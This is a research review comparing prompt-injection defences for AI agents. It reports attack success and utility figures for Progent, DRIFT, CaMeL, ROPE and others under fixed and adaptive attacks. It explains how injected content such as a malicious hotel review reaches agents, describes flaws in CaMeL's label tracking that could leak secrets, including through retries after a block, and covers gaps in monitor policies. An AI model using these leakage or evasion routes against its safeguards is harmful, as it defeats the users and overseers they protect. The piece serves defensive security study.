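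Generated attacks at least doubled DRIFT's failure rate on every model, which is consistent with DRIFT's reliance on a model's judgment during the run. Progent's failure rate rose on some models and fell on others, while CaMeL's hardly changed.

All of CaMeL's failures were in the travel suite. *The LLMbda Calculus* attributes a similar failure in CaMeL's original tests to AgentDojo's scoring, which can count an attack as successful when the agent merely quotes a malicious hotel review. The failures here may have the same cause. CaMeL also reduced utility, which ranged from 26.3% to 52.6%, compared with 63.2% to 89.5% for undefended agents.

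The fourth system, ROPE, blocks a call if a sensitive argument came from untrusted content. On GPT-4o-mini, generated attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time, and utility fell from 66.7% to 59.6%. Ma and several colleagues also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

Some rates were lower under the generated attacks because Ma and colleagues required each injection to differ from the existing attacks that started the search. A real attacker would use whichever kind worked better. The rates for Progent and DRIFT are also lower bounds. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed the attacks against versions that used a cheaper model to help enforce the rules, then tested them against versions that used GPT-4o.

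The AutoDojo tests also covered AgentDyn's tasks, but left out CaMeL because it would have needed many new policies. In the daily life suite with GPT-4o-mini, Progent let the agent complete only 5% of the user's tasks, yet the fixed attack succeeded 31% of the time and generated attacks 28.5%. The policies themselves blocked actions the user needed and allowed ones the attacker could use, so enforcing them perfectly wouldn't have fixed either problem.

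### The results side by side

The table groups the main results by test. Where there are two figures, the first is for an undefended agent. Utility figures are for runs without an attack unless marked otherwise.

| System | Tester | Model | Attack | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Adaptive | 52.4% → 7.7% | 66.7% → 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Adaptive | 52.4% → 6.4% | 66.7% → 49.1% |
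| CaMeL | Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Adaptive | 52.4% → 0.0% | 66.7% → 26.3% |
| ROPE | Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Adaptive | 52.4% → 4.4% | 66.7% → 59.6% |
| Progent | Li and colleagues, AgentDyn | GPT-4o | Fixed | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 6.7% |
| DRIFT | Li and colleagues, AgentDyn | GPT-4o | Fixed | 37.8% → 0.8% | 53.3% → 30.0% |
| CaMeL | Li and colleagues, AgentDyn | GPT-4o | Fixed | 37.8% → 0.0% | 53.3% → 0.0% |
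| Progent | Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45.2% → 27.1%, under attack |
| Progent | Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Adaptive | 2.6% | 25.8%, under attack |
| Progent | Its designers | GPT-4o | Fixed | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| CaMeL | Its designers | o3 | Fixed | None within its threat model | 84% → 77%, under attack |
| CaMeL | *The LLMbda Calculus* | MiMo-v2.5 | Fixed, banking only | 0% of completed runs | 37.5% |
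| FIDES | Its designers | GPT-4o | Fixed | 0%, after discounting three cases | 84.3% → 50.0% |
| RTBAS | Its designers | GPT-4o | Fixed | No policy violations | Down by 7.4% to 10% |
| PACE | Its designers | Not comparable | Adaptive | 0 of 30 targets | Down by at most 3 points |

The four rows from Ma and colleagues can be compared with one another because they share the same model, tasks and attacker. The three AgentDyn rows can also be compared with one another, as can the two from Narisetty and colleagues. Comparisons between these groups are unreliable. For example, Progent's utility was 63.2% in one test and 6.7% in another, but the difference reflects the models and tasks as well as the defence.

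The designers' own results are the hardest to compare. FIDES's 50.0% and CaMeL's 77% come from different models and policies, and only CaMeL's was measured under attack. PACE's 30 targets were all actions the user hadn't authorised, so PACE's search didn't look for harm through permitted actions.

None of the FIDES or RTBAS results in the table comes from an adaptive attack. Ma and colleagues tested one frontier model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but only undefended and with the PIGuard classifier. Their results for CaMeL and ROPE therefore don't show how well information-flow control withstands an adaptive attacker when a frontier model runs the agent. CaMeL's planner never reads the injection, so a more capable planner shouldn't give the attacker a new way in, but it may write more flexible programs that depend more heavily on the policy checks.

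### What a proof covers and what needs a test

A proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. *The LLMbda Calculus* proves non-interference, the stricter alternative to explicit secrecy, for every program in its language, including programs that a model writes during the task. For integrity, this means that changing the untrusted inputs can't change the probabilities of the trusted results, though it may affect whether the program finishes. The property holds even if the attacker controls the model completely. The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, and the proof describes the same interpreter code that runs the agent.

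The guarantee still depends on the developer labelling every source correctly and putting a check in front of every sensitive tool. It also doesn't protect against untrusted text that the program endorses, which is how the two attacks on Randori succeeded.

CaMeL has no comparable proof, and *The LLMbda Calculus* describes flaws in CaMeL's tracking that fixed attacks are unlikely to reveal. In a simplified example of one flaw, a program sets a public flag to "true", then changes it to "false" only if a private bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the line that changes the flag never runs, so CaMeL never marks the flag as private. The program can then send an email if the flag is still "true", and the recipient learns that the balance is high.

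Another flaw is in the code that lets CaMeL's planner try again after the policy blocks a program. This code runs outside the part of the system that tracks labels, so the system doesn't track that a block can depend on private data. An attacker able to exploit the retries could extract a secret one bit at a time.

Only tests and reviews can show whether the labels and policies suit a particular deployment. A proof that an agent pays only approved accounts doesn't help if the attacker's account is on the approved list. Tests are also the only way to learn how many tasks the agent still completes, how often a policy-writing model makes mistakes, and what people approve when they're tired.

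Even a test that finds no successful attacks gives only limited evidence that label checks work. AgentDojo's banking suite has 144 pairs of user task and attack. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool or file that the plan for the user's task would never use, so separating the planner from untrusted text usually stops the attack without any label checks. Only the other 47 pairs test the labels properly. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, a perfect score on those 47, even after three runs of each, would be consistent with a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%.

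A proof that a monitor enforces its policy correctly also doesn't show whether the policy is missing rules. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* simulated a compromised model and gave each rule in the strictest monitor's policy a 20% chance of being absent. Average harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62 out of 10, although the monitor enforced every remaining rule correctly.
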